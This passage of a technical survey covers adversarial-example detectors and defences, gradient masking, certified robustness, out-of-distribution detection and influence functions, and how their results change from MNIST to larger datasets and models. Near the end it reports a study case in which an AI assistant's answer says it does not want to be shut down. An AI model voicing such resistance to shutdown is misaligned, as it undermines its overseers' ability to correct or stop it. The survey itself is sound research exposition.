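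Grosse and colleagues retrained a classifier with an additional class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, it detected 98.5% of ordinary attacks. But an adaptive attack succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of 2.26, up only slightly from 2.05 for an undefended network. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network as the detector. It detected about 98% of ordinary attacks, but an adaptive attack again succeeded every time, with a distortion of 2.31.

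Keeping the detector's parameters secret did not help. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data and let the defender train on the other half. The attacker built a copy of the defended network, attacked the copy and used the resulting images on the original. They worked 98% of the time, with almost the same distortion as attacks on an undefended network (5.3 compared with 5.1).

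The detectors' success against ordinary attacks was also largely limited to MNIST. On CIFAR-10, detecting 70% of ordinary attacks also meant rejecting 40% of unaltered pictures. Neither group had claimed that its detector worked on CIFAR-10. An MNIST result of 98.5% was misleading because it depended on both the dataset and an attacker who ignored the detector.

Other detectors failed on MNIST for similar reasons. Blurring each image with a 3 by 3 average removed 80% of the weaker adversarial examples. But a blur is equivalent to one more convolutional layer, and once Carlini and Wagner included that layer in the attack, it needed no more distortion than it did without the defence. Bhagoji and colleagues reduced each MNIST image to a few principal components, the directions along which the images vary most. With 25 components instead of all 784, their network was nearly three times as hard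 to attack, but it was still less accurate and easier to attack than almost any ordinary convolutional network. Reducing the images in the same way did not make a convolutional network harder to attack.

Testing a defence on a larger dataset does not make up for testing it against a weak attack. Li and Li developed a detector on ImageNet that chains together several simple classifiers, each applied to one layer of the network. Against an early attack, the first classifier caught 80% of adversarial examples without rejecting any ordinary images. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, it caught 62% on MNIST and rejected 37% of ordinary images. The full chain rejected 92% of ordinary images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the test on ImageNet, but cited earlier evidence that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack.

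### Detectors that did better on MNIST than elsewhere

The best detector on MNIST, which Feinman and colleagues proposed, uses kernel density estimation. Let h(x) be the activation of the network's last hidden layer for image x, and let X be the set of training images with the label that the network has given x. The detector computes

KDE(x) = (1/|X|) · Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

summing over all images s in X, where σ controls how quickly the contribution of a training image falls with distance. An image with many close neighbours in its class scores high, and one that resembles few training images scores low. The detector rejects images below a threshold.

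On MNIST, this detector caught ordinary attacks, and an adaptive attack needed a mean distortion of 3.81 to evade it, a level at which people begin to notice that something is wrong with the picture. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples scored as more normal than the images they were made from. Carlini and Wagner explain the difference by noting that the detector in effect compares an image with its nearest neighbours. An almost identical technique was already known to protect MNIST classifiers.

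Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector relied on their finding that adversarial examples put unusually large weight on the last principal components, along which ordinary images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on MNIST and traced it to the border pixels. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the border pixels are nearly always exactly zero, and the last principal components consist mostly of those pixels. Ordinary attacks change the border slightly, which makes the last components jump, so the detector was checking whether the border was black. On CIFAR-10, where pictures fill the whole frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between ordinary images and adversarial examples. Even on MNIST, an attacker can avoid detection by leaving the last components unchanged.

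One detector partly reversed the pattern. Feinman and colleagues also proposed running a network many times with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, and rejecting images for which the answers vary. This caught 75% of ordinary attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They traced the failure to a badly scaled term in their own objective, which made the search stall. A revised attack that aimed to fool many random versions of the network at once succeeded 98% of the time.

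If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have credited the detector with protection that it did not give. The corrected attack still needed more distortion than for any other CIFAR-10 detector in the study:

| Detector | Mean distortion on MNIST, undefended and defended | Mean distortion on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional class (Grosse and colleagues) | 2.05 → 2.26 | Rose by less than 5% |
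| Separate detector network (Gong and colleagues) | 2.05 → 2.31 | Rose by less than 5% |
| Detector on inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | Developers made no claim | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Kernel density | 2.05 → 3.81 | Ordinary attacks already evaded it |
| Dropout | 2.05 → 3.68 | Rose about fivefold, to 1.1 |

Dropout gave a larger relative improvement on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. But a distortion of 1.1 is still invisible in a CIFAR-10 image, while one of 3.68 is nearly visible on an MNIST digit. Whether the defence carried over to CIFAR-10 depends on whether it is judged by the attacker's effort or by what a viewer can see. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences not completely broken, and concluded that evaluating a defence on MNIST alone is not enough.

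### Why rounding protects a digit

MNIST is also easy to defend because most of its pixels are pure black or white. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) report in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that in an average MNIST image more than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The usual attack budget on MNIST is an L∞ distance of 0.3, which lets an attacker change every pixel by up to 0.3.

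Suppose the defender rounds every pixel before classifying the image, so that values below 0.5 become 0 and the rest become 1. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, a dark pixel raised from 0.1 to 0.4 still rounds to 0, and a bright one lowered from 0.9 to 0.6 still rounds to 1. The attacker can only affect pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, such as one at 0.4 that rises to 0.7 and rounds to 1 instead of 0. About 47 of the 784 pixels, or 6%, are in this range.

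Tramèr and colleagues rounded the inputs to an ordinary network with no other defence. A multi-step attack with full access to the network produced an error rate of at most 11.4%, close to what the best training-based defence of the time achieved.

The same rounding defence does not carry over to colour pictures. A rounded digit is still clearly the same digit, but rounding a photograph to two values per colour channel removes most of what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Using more levels preserves the picture but adds thresholds, and an attacker can push nearby pixel values across each one. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. If pixel values were spread evenly over that scale, a single threshold would expose about 6% of them. Eight evenly spaced levels have seven thresholds, which would expose about 44%, and 17 levels would expose all of them. Values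 in real pictures are spread unevenly, but keeping more detail still exposes more of them.

Rounding also protects against only one kind of change. Tramèr and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 20 degrees before running the same attack, and accuracy fell to 65%. When they also flipped five random pixels per image, it fell below 50%. The training-based defence did equally badly on both tests. Without an attack, the networks misclassified fewer than 5% of the rotated digits.

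### Adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The training-based defence in that comparison came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Adversarial training means attacking the network while it trains and teaching it to classify the attacked images correctly. They expressed this as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

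Here θ is the network's parameters, y is the correct label of image x, δ is the attacker's change and L is the network's error. The inner part finds the worst change within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the network to withstand it. Solving the inner part exactly is infeasible, so they approximated it with PGD from a random starting point. When they restarted PGD 100,000 times on several images, the error always ended at similar values. They took this as evidence that PGD finds nearly the worst change that any gradient-based attack could find.

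| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget (L∞) | 0.3 | 8/255, about 0.031 |
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Accuracy under the strongest attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The CIFAR-10 result is weaker than the last row suggests, because the attacker had only about a tenth of the MNIST budget and took 20 steps from one starting point instead of 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Adversarial training still gave protection on CIFAR-10, where an equally large network trained without it kept only 3.5% accuracy under the same attack. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

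They also examined the MNIST network to see what it had learned. The first layer had 32 filters, of which the network used only three, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter does not look for a shape. It multiplies the pixel by a constant a, subtracts another constant b and replaces negative results with zero:

ReLU(a·x − b)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, any pixel below 0.2 still gives zero after an attacker raises it by 0.3. Adversarial training had thus produced a soft version of rounding that the researchers had not built in. Like rounding, it relies on two-valued pixels, and it has no obvious equivalent for colour pictures.

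The network did more than round its inputs. Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test image. This may be partly because the filters are weaker than true rounding. They suppress changes to dark pixels, but when an attacker lowers a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, the example filter's output falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the later layers have to learn to cope with this.

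Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, tested the adversarially trained network with a much wider set of attacks and compared it with rounding and their own defence, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS). ABS trains a separate generative model for each digit class and chooses the class whose model best reproduces the image. The figures are accuracies within three budgets, with all the attacks for each measure combined.

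| Network | L∞ up to 0.3 | L2 up to 1.5 | L0 up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Convolutional network with rounding | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS without rounding | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS with rounding | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Rounding kept 64% accuracy, compared with nearly 89% in the earlier result. Schott and colleagues also rounded the images during training, but much of the gap probably comes from running more attacks. At a budget of 0.3, adversarial training was clearly better than rounding. But the median L∞ distance an attacker needed was 0.34 for both, so the advantage depends on testing at exactly the budget used in training.

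The two ABS rows show how strongly the L∞ score on MNIST depends on rounding. Adding rounding to nearly the same model raised L∞ accuracy from 8% to 77% but lowered L2 accuracy from 80% to 39%. Rounding makes small changes harmless, but it turns a change that just crosses the threshold into a complete flip from black to white. An attacker with an L2 budget can use all of it to push a few pixels across the threshold.

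The adversarially trained network had the lowest L0 accuracy, below that of an undefended network. Mądry and colleagues had reported that it was also fairly robust by the L2 measure, with a median distance above 5. Schott and colleagues measured a median of 1.4, using an attack that relies on the network's answers rather than its gradients. This does not refute the main claim, which concerned L∞ changes, but it shows that even the strongest defence on MNIST was robust mainly to the kind of change it was trained against.

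ABS did not carry over easily to CIFAR-10, where it classified only 54% of unchanged images correctly in a preliminary experiment. Using one generative model per class also takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, although Schott and colleagues expected better generative models to help.

### Defences that hide the gradient

A defence can stop gradient-based attacks without making the network more robust. If the gradient is missing, random or misleading, an attack that follows it fails to find adversarial examples, even though they are as close to the original image as before. Researchers call this gradient masking.

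A network trained against FGSM alone often resists FGSM but not stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a large network this way and measured 95.1% accuracy under FGSM, higher than its 90.3% on unchanged images, but 0.0% under PGD. Tramèr and colleagues explain that FGSM assumes the error grows linearly in the direction of the gradient. The network can lower its training error by becoming robust, but it is often easier to learn an error surface that bends near each training image, where FGSM's assumption then fails.

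An Inception v3 model that an earlier study had trained on ImageNet to resist a single-step attack had an error rate of 26.6% under that attack. Adding a small random step first, to move away from the sharply curved part of the loss surface around the image, raised the error rate to 64.8%. Images made to fool a different, undefended network also caused more errors than the direct attack, up to 36.3%. This should not happen if the direct attack works properly, since it uses strictly more information about the defended model.

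The same problem occurs on MNIST. One of their small networks, trained against FGSM, had an error rate of 2.2% under FGSM and 14.8% when a random step preceded it. Another, trained against the attack with the random step, kept over 90% accuracy under that attack but 18.0% under PGD. The failure therefore has little to do with scale, and a stronger attack on MNIST would have exposed it with little compute.

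Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined all nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations whose developers claimed, without a mathematical proof, robustness to a fully informed attacker. They found that seven depended on hidden gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limit on image changes that each defence's developers had chosen.

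| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy developers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, which resembles rounding to ten levels. Since the encoding changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, and the developers' own attack worked poorly against it. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when computing the network's answer, but used a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Against this attack, the encoding gave no measurable protection. Combining it with adversarial training gave less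 protection than adversarial training alone, probably because the network had trained against the weaker attack.

One of the input transformations, which reduces the number of levels that each colour value can take, was even more similar to the MNIST trick. Its developers tested it on ImageNet photographs. Athalye and colleagues bypassed it by treating the rounding as if it did nothing when they computed the gradient.

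Their attacks on randomised defences averaged the gradient over many random draws instead of using a single draw. The developers of random resizing had considered a broader attack of this kind and dismissed it as computationally impossible. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards images to which the model assigns high probability. Its developers had likewise considered an attack on the whole defence impractical, because the gradient vanishes over the model's many steps.

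The published results often contained signs that the attacks were too weak. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, adversarial images transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger direct attack reduced it only to 80%. Another check is to raise the attack budget until every defence must fail. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be that accurate. The attack must have missed most of the available adversarial examples.

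The study by Athalye and colleagues is less informative about how small and large settings differ. When a defence's developers had claimed security on both MNIST and another dataset, Athalye and colleagues tested it only on the larger one. Their results therefore do not show whether thermometer encoding, for instance, worked on MNIST but failed on the larger dataset. It may well protect digit classifiers, since it amounts to rounding pixel values and most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white.

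Athalye and colleagues tested only one of the nine defences, Defense-GAN, on MNIST, because its developers made no claim for CIFAR-10. Defense-GAN uses a generative model trained on ordinary images, and replaces each input with the closest image the model can produce. The researchers found adversarial examples among the images the model can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged and so fail every time. The real version searches imperfectly and sometimes alters them, so the practical attack succeeded on only 45% of images.

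Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not hide their gradients. The attacks left it with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with what Mądry and colleagues had reported. The other was a variant that needs less computation. It kept 15% accuracy against perturbations half as large, about what its developers had claimed.

### Robustness on ImageNet

Adversarial training was slow to reach ImageNet because training against PGD takes many times as much computation as ordinary training. PGD needs one pass through the network for every step. Early attempts used single-step attacks, which need less computation but led to the masking described above. Tramèr and colleagues addressed this by training on adversarial examples made for other, fixed networks. The network in training could not weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients.

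Their best ImageNet network misclassified 27.0% of images under the strongest attack transferred from other networks, compared with 44.4% for an undefended network of the same type. It also came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition that used such transferred attacks. But it did not withstand multi-step attacks that used its own gradients, so it was robust only to attackers who could not see its parameters, a weaker claim than the one for MNIST.

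Later groups with more computing power trained ImageNet networks directly against multi-step attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that began in 2020, ranks such networks using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. By 2024, the best CIFAR-10 networks kept about 74% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, and the best ImageNet networks kept about 60% at 4/255. Adversarial training therefore worked beyond MNIST, but at budgets far below the 0.3 used there. These figures are upper limits, because an attack designed for a particular network could reduce its accuracy further.

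Certified defences avoid this uncertainty by proving that no change within a given distance can alter the answer. The early ones covered only small changes on small datasets. For ABS on MNIST, Schott and colleagues proved a mean L2 distance of 0.69, compared with 0.48 for an earlier certified method. Their best attacks needed a median distance of 2.3, so a correct guarantee can still be far below the distance that real attacks need.

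Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, extended these guarantees to ImageNet. It classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common class appears with probability p₁ and the next most common with probability p₂. Then no change with an L2 distance below

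R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.98 and p₂ = 0.02, R is about 0.51. The method scales because the proof treats the network as a black box and depends only on how often each answer appears. Earlier proofs had to follow the possible changes through every layer, which becomes harder as networks grow.

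On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy against L2 changes of up to 0.5. The guarantee covers every attack within that limit, including future ones, apart from a small chance of error in estimating the probabilities from samples. The limit is small for such large images. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture, each can change by about 0.0013, roughly a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The L2 limit of 1.5 that Schott and colleagues used on MNIST allows about 0.054 per pixel, roughly 40 times as much.

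## The same method rerun on larger datasets and networks

The clearest evidence about the effect of size comes from rerunning a method on a larger dataset or network and measuring success the same way. Researchers have done this for detectors of unfamiliar images, for influence functions (which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction) and for networks that estimate their own uncertainty.

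### Detecting unfamiliar images

An image classifier has to choose one of its classes, so a network trained on plants and sea animals will give a plant or animal name to a photograph of a truck. An OOD detector tries to reject such pictures. Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose detector of adversarial examples turned out to be checking the black borders of MNIST digits, also proposed what became the usual baseline for this task. It needs no extra training. The classifier computes a score fᵢ(x) for each class i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

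pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest class probability a network outputs for an image. The detector accepts an image if its MSP is above a threshold, on the assumption that unfamiliar images have lower MSPs.

To compare detectors, researchers set each one's threshold so that it accepts 95% of test images from the classes the network knows. They then measure the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts, called the false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. A perfect detector would have an FPR95 of 0%, and one that scored images at random would have an FPR95 of 95%.

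*MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) measured how the FPR95 of the MSP detector changes with the number of classes. It used 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, then 200, 300 and so on up to all 1,000, with 700 training images per class. The type of network, the image size and the unfamiliar images stayed the same. The unfamiliar images were plants from species absent from ImageNet, two sets of nature scenes and a set of textures. On average, the detector wrongly accepted 17.34% of them with 50 classes and 76.94% with 1,000.

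In that experiment the total number of training images grew with the number of classes, from 35,000 to 700,000. Huang and Li therefore ran a control that fixed the total at 35,000, so that each class had 700 images when there were 50 classes but only 35 when there were 1,000. The detector got worse faster in the control than when every class kept its 700 images. On the plant images, its FPR95 rose by about 57 percentage points instead of 42. More training data therefore reduced the harm from adding classes, but most of it remained.

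The networks had already trained on all of ImageNet, and in the main experiments Huang and Li retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's features into class scores. The damage therefore probably arose in that layer. The 50-class networks also used features learned from all 1,000 classes, so a network trained from scratch on 50 classes might not do as well.

### Why more classes hurt, and what grouping repairs

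Huang and Li argue that the detector has to draw a boundary around all the known classes at once, which becomes more complicated as classes are added. The softmax formula suggests a more specific mechanism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network is trained on 50 very different classes, one of which is a breed of terrier. A photograph of that terrier scores 8 for its class and 0 for the other 49, giving an MSP of 0.98. An unfamiliar object that looks a little like one known class scores 7 for that class and 0 for the rest, giving an MSP of 0.96, so the detector can still tell the two apart.

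Now suppose the network has 1,000 classes, including two similar terrier breeds that each score 7 for the same photograph. The terrier's MSP falls to 0.34, because the two breeds split the probability between them and the other 998 classes each take a little. The unfamiliar object has no second class scoring nearly as high, so its MSP is 0.52 and it looks more familiar than the terrier. The network is no worse at recognising dogs in general, but its confidence is now divided among classes that don't need to be told apart to detect unfamiliar images.

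The remedy that Huang and Li propose follows from this. They divide the 1,000 classes into the eight broad groups that ImageNet's own hierarchy provides, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and compute a separate softmax within each group. Every group also gets an extra class called "others". During training, a picture of a dog has its breed as the correct answer in the animal group and "others" as the correct answer in the remaining seven. An unfamiliar picture should get a high probability for "others" in every group, so the detector uses the lowest of these probabilities:

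S(x) = −min over groups k of p(others | x, group k)

The minimum others score (MOS) handles terriers well, because confusion between breeds does not raise the probability of "others" in the animal group.

As the number of classes rose from 50 to 1,000 at 700 images each, the FPR95 of MOS on the plant images rose by less than 5 points, against 42 for MSP. Huang and Li also compared it with other detectors on the full set of 1,000 classes, averaging over the four sets of unfamiliar images:

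| Detector | What it scores | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Largest class probability | 76.96% |
| ODIN | MSP after rescaling the scores and slightly altering the image | 72.99% |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the nearest class average in activation space | 81.69% |
| Energy | A sum over all class scores, without converting them to probabilities | 71.03% |
| KL matching | Difference between the image's probabilities and each class's typical ones | 54.30% |
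| MOS | Lowest probability of "others" | 39.97% |

Researchers had developed MSP, ODIN, Mahalanobis and Energy mainly on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis detector accepted 96.34% of the unfamiliar plant images as familiar, slightly worse than random scoring. But it accepted only 52.23% of the texture images, fewer than MSP, ODIN, Energy or MOS did.

How well grouping works depends on how the groups are chosen. Eight random groups lowered the average FPR95 only to 68.27%, and groups made by clustering similar classes lowered it only to 58.81%. With the hierarchy split into 789 groups, it rose to 81.42%, worse than MSP without groups. Grouping still left a detector that accepts 40% of unfamiliar pictures, far worse than plain MSP with 50 classes. On textures, KL matching did better than MOS.

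The number of classes is therefore the aspect of size that worsened the results here. However, results from Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, suggest that it matters mainly through how easily the network confuses the classes. They trained one ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet classes and another on 217 classes from Places, a large collection of scene photographs. The ImageNet network was right 78% of the time and the Places network 55%, although the Places network had fewer than half as many classes.

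The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a detector scores a random familiar image higher than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance. In the hardest test, where the unfamiliar images came from held-back classes of the same dataset, the MSP detector scored 0.785 for ImageNet and 0.589 for Places. With the Places network, it scored only 0.758 at telling random noise from photographs, which is normally the easiest test.

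No single detector did best on both datasets. ODIN led on the hardest ImageNet test with an AUROC of 0.852 but scored 0.474 on the same test for Places, below chance. The Mahalanobis detector scored lower than ODIN on ImageNet, at 0.689, but higher on Places, at 0.714. Roady and colleagues also tried training the network to be unsure about background images from outside its classes. On ImageNet, this raised the MSP detector's AUROC from 0.823 to 0.910 when the unfamiliar images came from a different dataset, but only from 0.785 to 0.795 on the hardest test. Suitable background images are also hard to find when there are a thousand known classes to exclude.

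Roady and colleagues did not run their detectors at increasing sizes, so their study cannot show how much any one detector's performance dropped as size increased. A later public benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5 (2023), runs the same detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and again no detector was best on all of them. Researchers still use the MSP detector as the baseline, and large-scale tests are now a normal part of the evaluation.

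### How influence functions work

Influence functions are a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to deep learning in 2017. They estimate how a model's prediction would change if one example had been missing from its training data. They use the already trained model, because retraining without each example is impractical for a large network and thousands of examples.

Let θ* be the trained parameters, L the loss (the measure of error that training minimises), n the number of training examples and z the example to remove. The estimated new parameters are

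θ₋z ≈ θ* + (1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters, and H is the Hessian of the average loss, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Removing an example moves the parameters less in directions where the loss curves more sharply.

The simplest model is a single number θ, fitted to ten data points by minimising the average of ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean of the points. Suppose the mean is 5 and one of the points is 15. The curvature H is 1 and the gradient for that point is 5 − 15 = −10, so removing it should move θ by −10/10, from 5 to 4. The mean of the other nine points is 35/9, or about 3.89, so the estimate is close, and it would be closer with more data.

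To predict the effect on a test example, the method multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the test example's loss:

change in L(z_test) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A large positive value means that the training example helped, because the loss on the test example would rise without it.

This derivation assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its surface is a single bowl with one lowest point. Retraining then always ends at that point, and H always has an inverse. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large parameters meets this assumption, but neural networks do not. Their loss surfaces have many low points, so retraining may end at a different one. H may also have no inverse, in which case researchers add a small constant λ to its diagonal, a step called damping. For a network with 25 million parameters, H has more than 600 trillion entries, so methods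 such as LiSSA approximate the product H⁻¹∇L step by step without storing H.

### Accuracy on deeper networks

Koh and Liang found that influence estimates agreed well with retraining for a convolutional network with about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this held for other networks. They computed influence estimates for a test image, took the 40 training images with the highest estimates, removed each in turn and retrained briefly from the trained parameters. They then calculated the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes in loss. The figures below are for the test image with the highest loss and networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

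| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small CNN (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

On both datasets the correlation fell as the networks became deeper. It was higher on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST for every network tested on both, although CIFAR-10 is harder and has larger images. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the size of a network relative to the difficulty of its data, since a ResNet50 has far more parameters than it needs for handwritten digits. Their results on Iris, a table of 150 flowers with four measurements each, were consistent with this explanation. Widening a one-layer network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Basu and colleagues also found that the loss surface curves more sharply in deeper networks, which makes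 the straight-line estimate less accurate.

The good result on the small CNN was also more limited than it had appeared. It held for the most influential training images, but the correlation was much lower for images nearer the middle of the range. The correlation also varied from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and without weight decay it fell to 0.35 on the image in the table. Evaluating the method on ordinary training images and several test images would have revealed much of this without a larger network.

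For each of two ImageNet test images, Basu and colleagues removed the 50 most influential training images one at a time and retrained a ResNet-50. The correlations between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining were below 0.15. But the retraining was itself unreliable. When they trained for two more epochs (passes through the data) with all the images in place, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could easily swamp the effect of removing one picture out of 1.28 million. The low correlations could therefore be due to unreliable retraining as easily as to wrong estimates. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images instead.

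### Is the test at fault?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different random starting points. They found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the correlation, and suggest that the earlier trend came from too few repetitions. They also criticised the use of rank correlation to check influence estimates, because it measures only the order of the changes, so a set of estimates can get 0.85 even when their sizes are badly wrong. During retraining, the loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped about on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left the low point where it started. The comparison would then no longer measure what the theory describes.

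Epifano and colleagues' objection to retraining is stronger than their objection to rank correlation. Basu and colleagues had also reported ordinary (Pearson) correlations, which do depend on the sizes of the changes, and these were similarly low for the deeper networks. Epifano and colleagues found that the correlation fell sharply as the number of parameters grew once they moved from Iris to MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that existing tests provide no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate, but by the same reasoning, those tests provide little evidence that the estimates are accurate on large networks.

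*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the gap between influence-function estimates and actual retraining into five parts. The first arises because an influence function describes a small step away from the trained parameters, while a network retrained from scratch may end up with very different ones. The second comes from damping, which in effect penalises any move away from the current parameters. The third arises because researchers normally stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer. Only the last two are errors of calculation, one from treating a curved response as a straight line and the other from approximating H⁻¹∇L, the inverse Hessian times the loss gradient. Across image, text and tabular data, the first three parts were much larger than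 the last two.

Bae and colleagues therefore define a different quantity that influence functions do approximate well, called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the parameters when training stopped, ε the weight of the removed example and f(θ, x) the network's output. The PBRF is the θ that minimises

average of D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε · L(z; θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term keeps the outputs on the training data close to what they were, with the difference measured by a Bregman divergence, D. The second makes the network do worse on the example to be removed, and the third keeps the parameters close to their old values. The PBRF therefore describes how the network would change if it forgot one example and otherwise changed as little as possible.

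They compared influence estimates with all three quantities on networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The figures are Pearson correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

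The correlations with retraining are poor even for small networks, which seems to contradict the 0.83 that Basu and colleagues reported for LeNet by the same measure. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of training images, since Bae and colleagues removed 20 at random, while Basu and colleagues chose the 40 with the highest estimated influence. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and the size of the disagreement.

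This result explains the failure well but fixes it only by changing what the method is meant to estimate. An influence function is by construction a linear approximation to the PBRF, so a high correlation between the two confirms that the calculation is sound but does not show that the PBRF is the quantity a user wants. Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF works for finding mislabelled examples, but the method still gives no reliable estimate of what a deep network would have done without certain training data. Later researchers have largely accepted the new target. Barez and colleagues present the PBRF as the classical answer to the poor performance of the original formula, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it as the reference for judging estimates of the influence of whole groups.

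### Influence functions on language models

Before 2023, influence functions had been applied only to models with up to about 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion. It uses EK-FAC, which approximates H one layer at a time, writing each layer's part as a product of two much smaller matrices. This makes the inverse easy to compute once and reuse for every question, while LiSSA has to start again each time.

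They checked EK-FAC's accuracy against the PBRF on small tabular datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and better than a simple product of the two gradients that leaves out H. They did not compare it with retraining, which would have taken too much computation. They also did not run the PBRF check on the three larger models, so their evidence for its accuracy covers only models of up to 810 million parameters.

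Influence functions seemed to give better explanations at larger scale. One test case was an answer in which an AI assistant says it does not want to be shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training passages merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing" in articles about colonial churches and Israeli politics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a scene from a novel about a computer named Hal and a story about a man dying in the desert. As the models grew, the passages became more closely related to the answer in theme.

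A plausible list of passages, like a crisp saliency map, is weak evidence of accuracy because readers tend to find the connections they expect. By default, Grosse and colleagues left out passages whose influence came from only a few tokens because these often looked irrelevant, though it was unclear whether they were errors or real effects. The researchers searched at least 10 million sequences for each case, only a fraction of the training data. They also warn that the method probably misses changes such as the formation of new circuits during training, because the PBRF describes only small movements around the final parameters.

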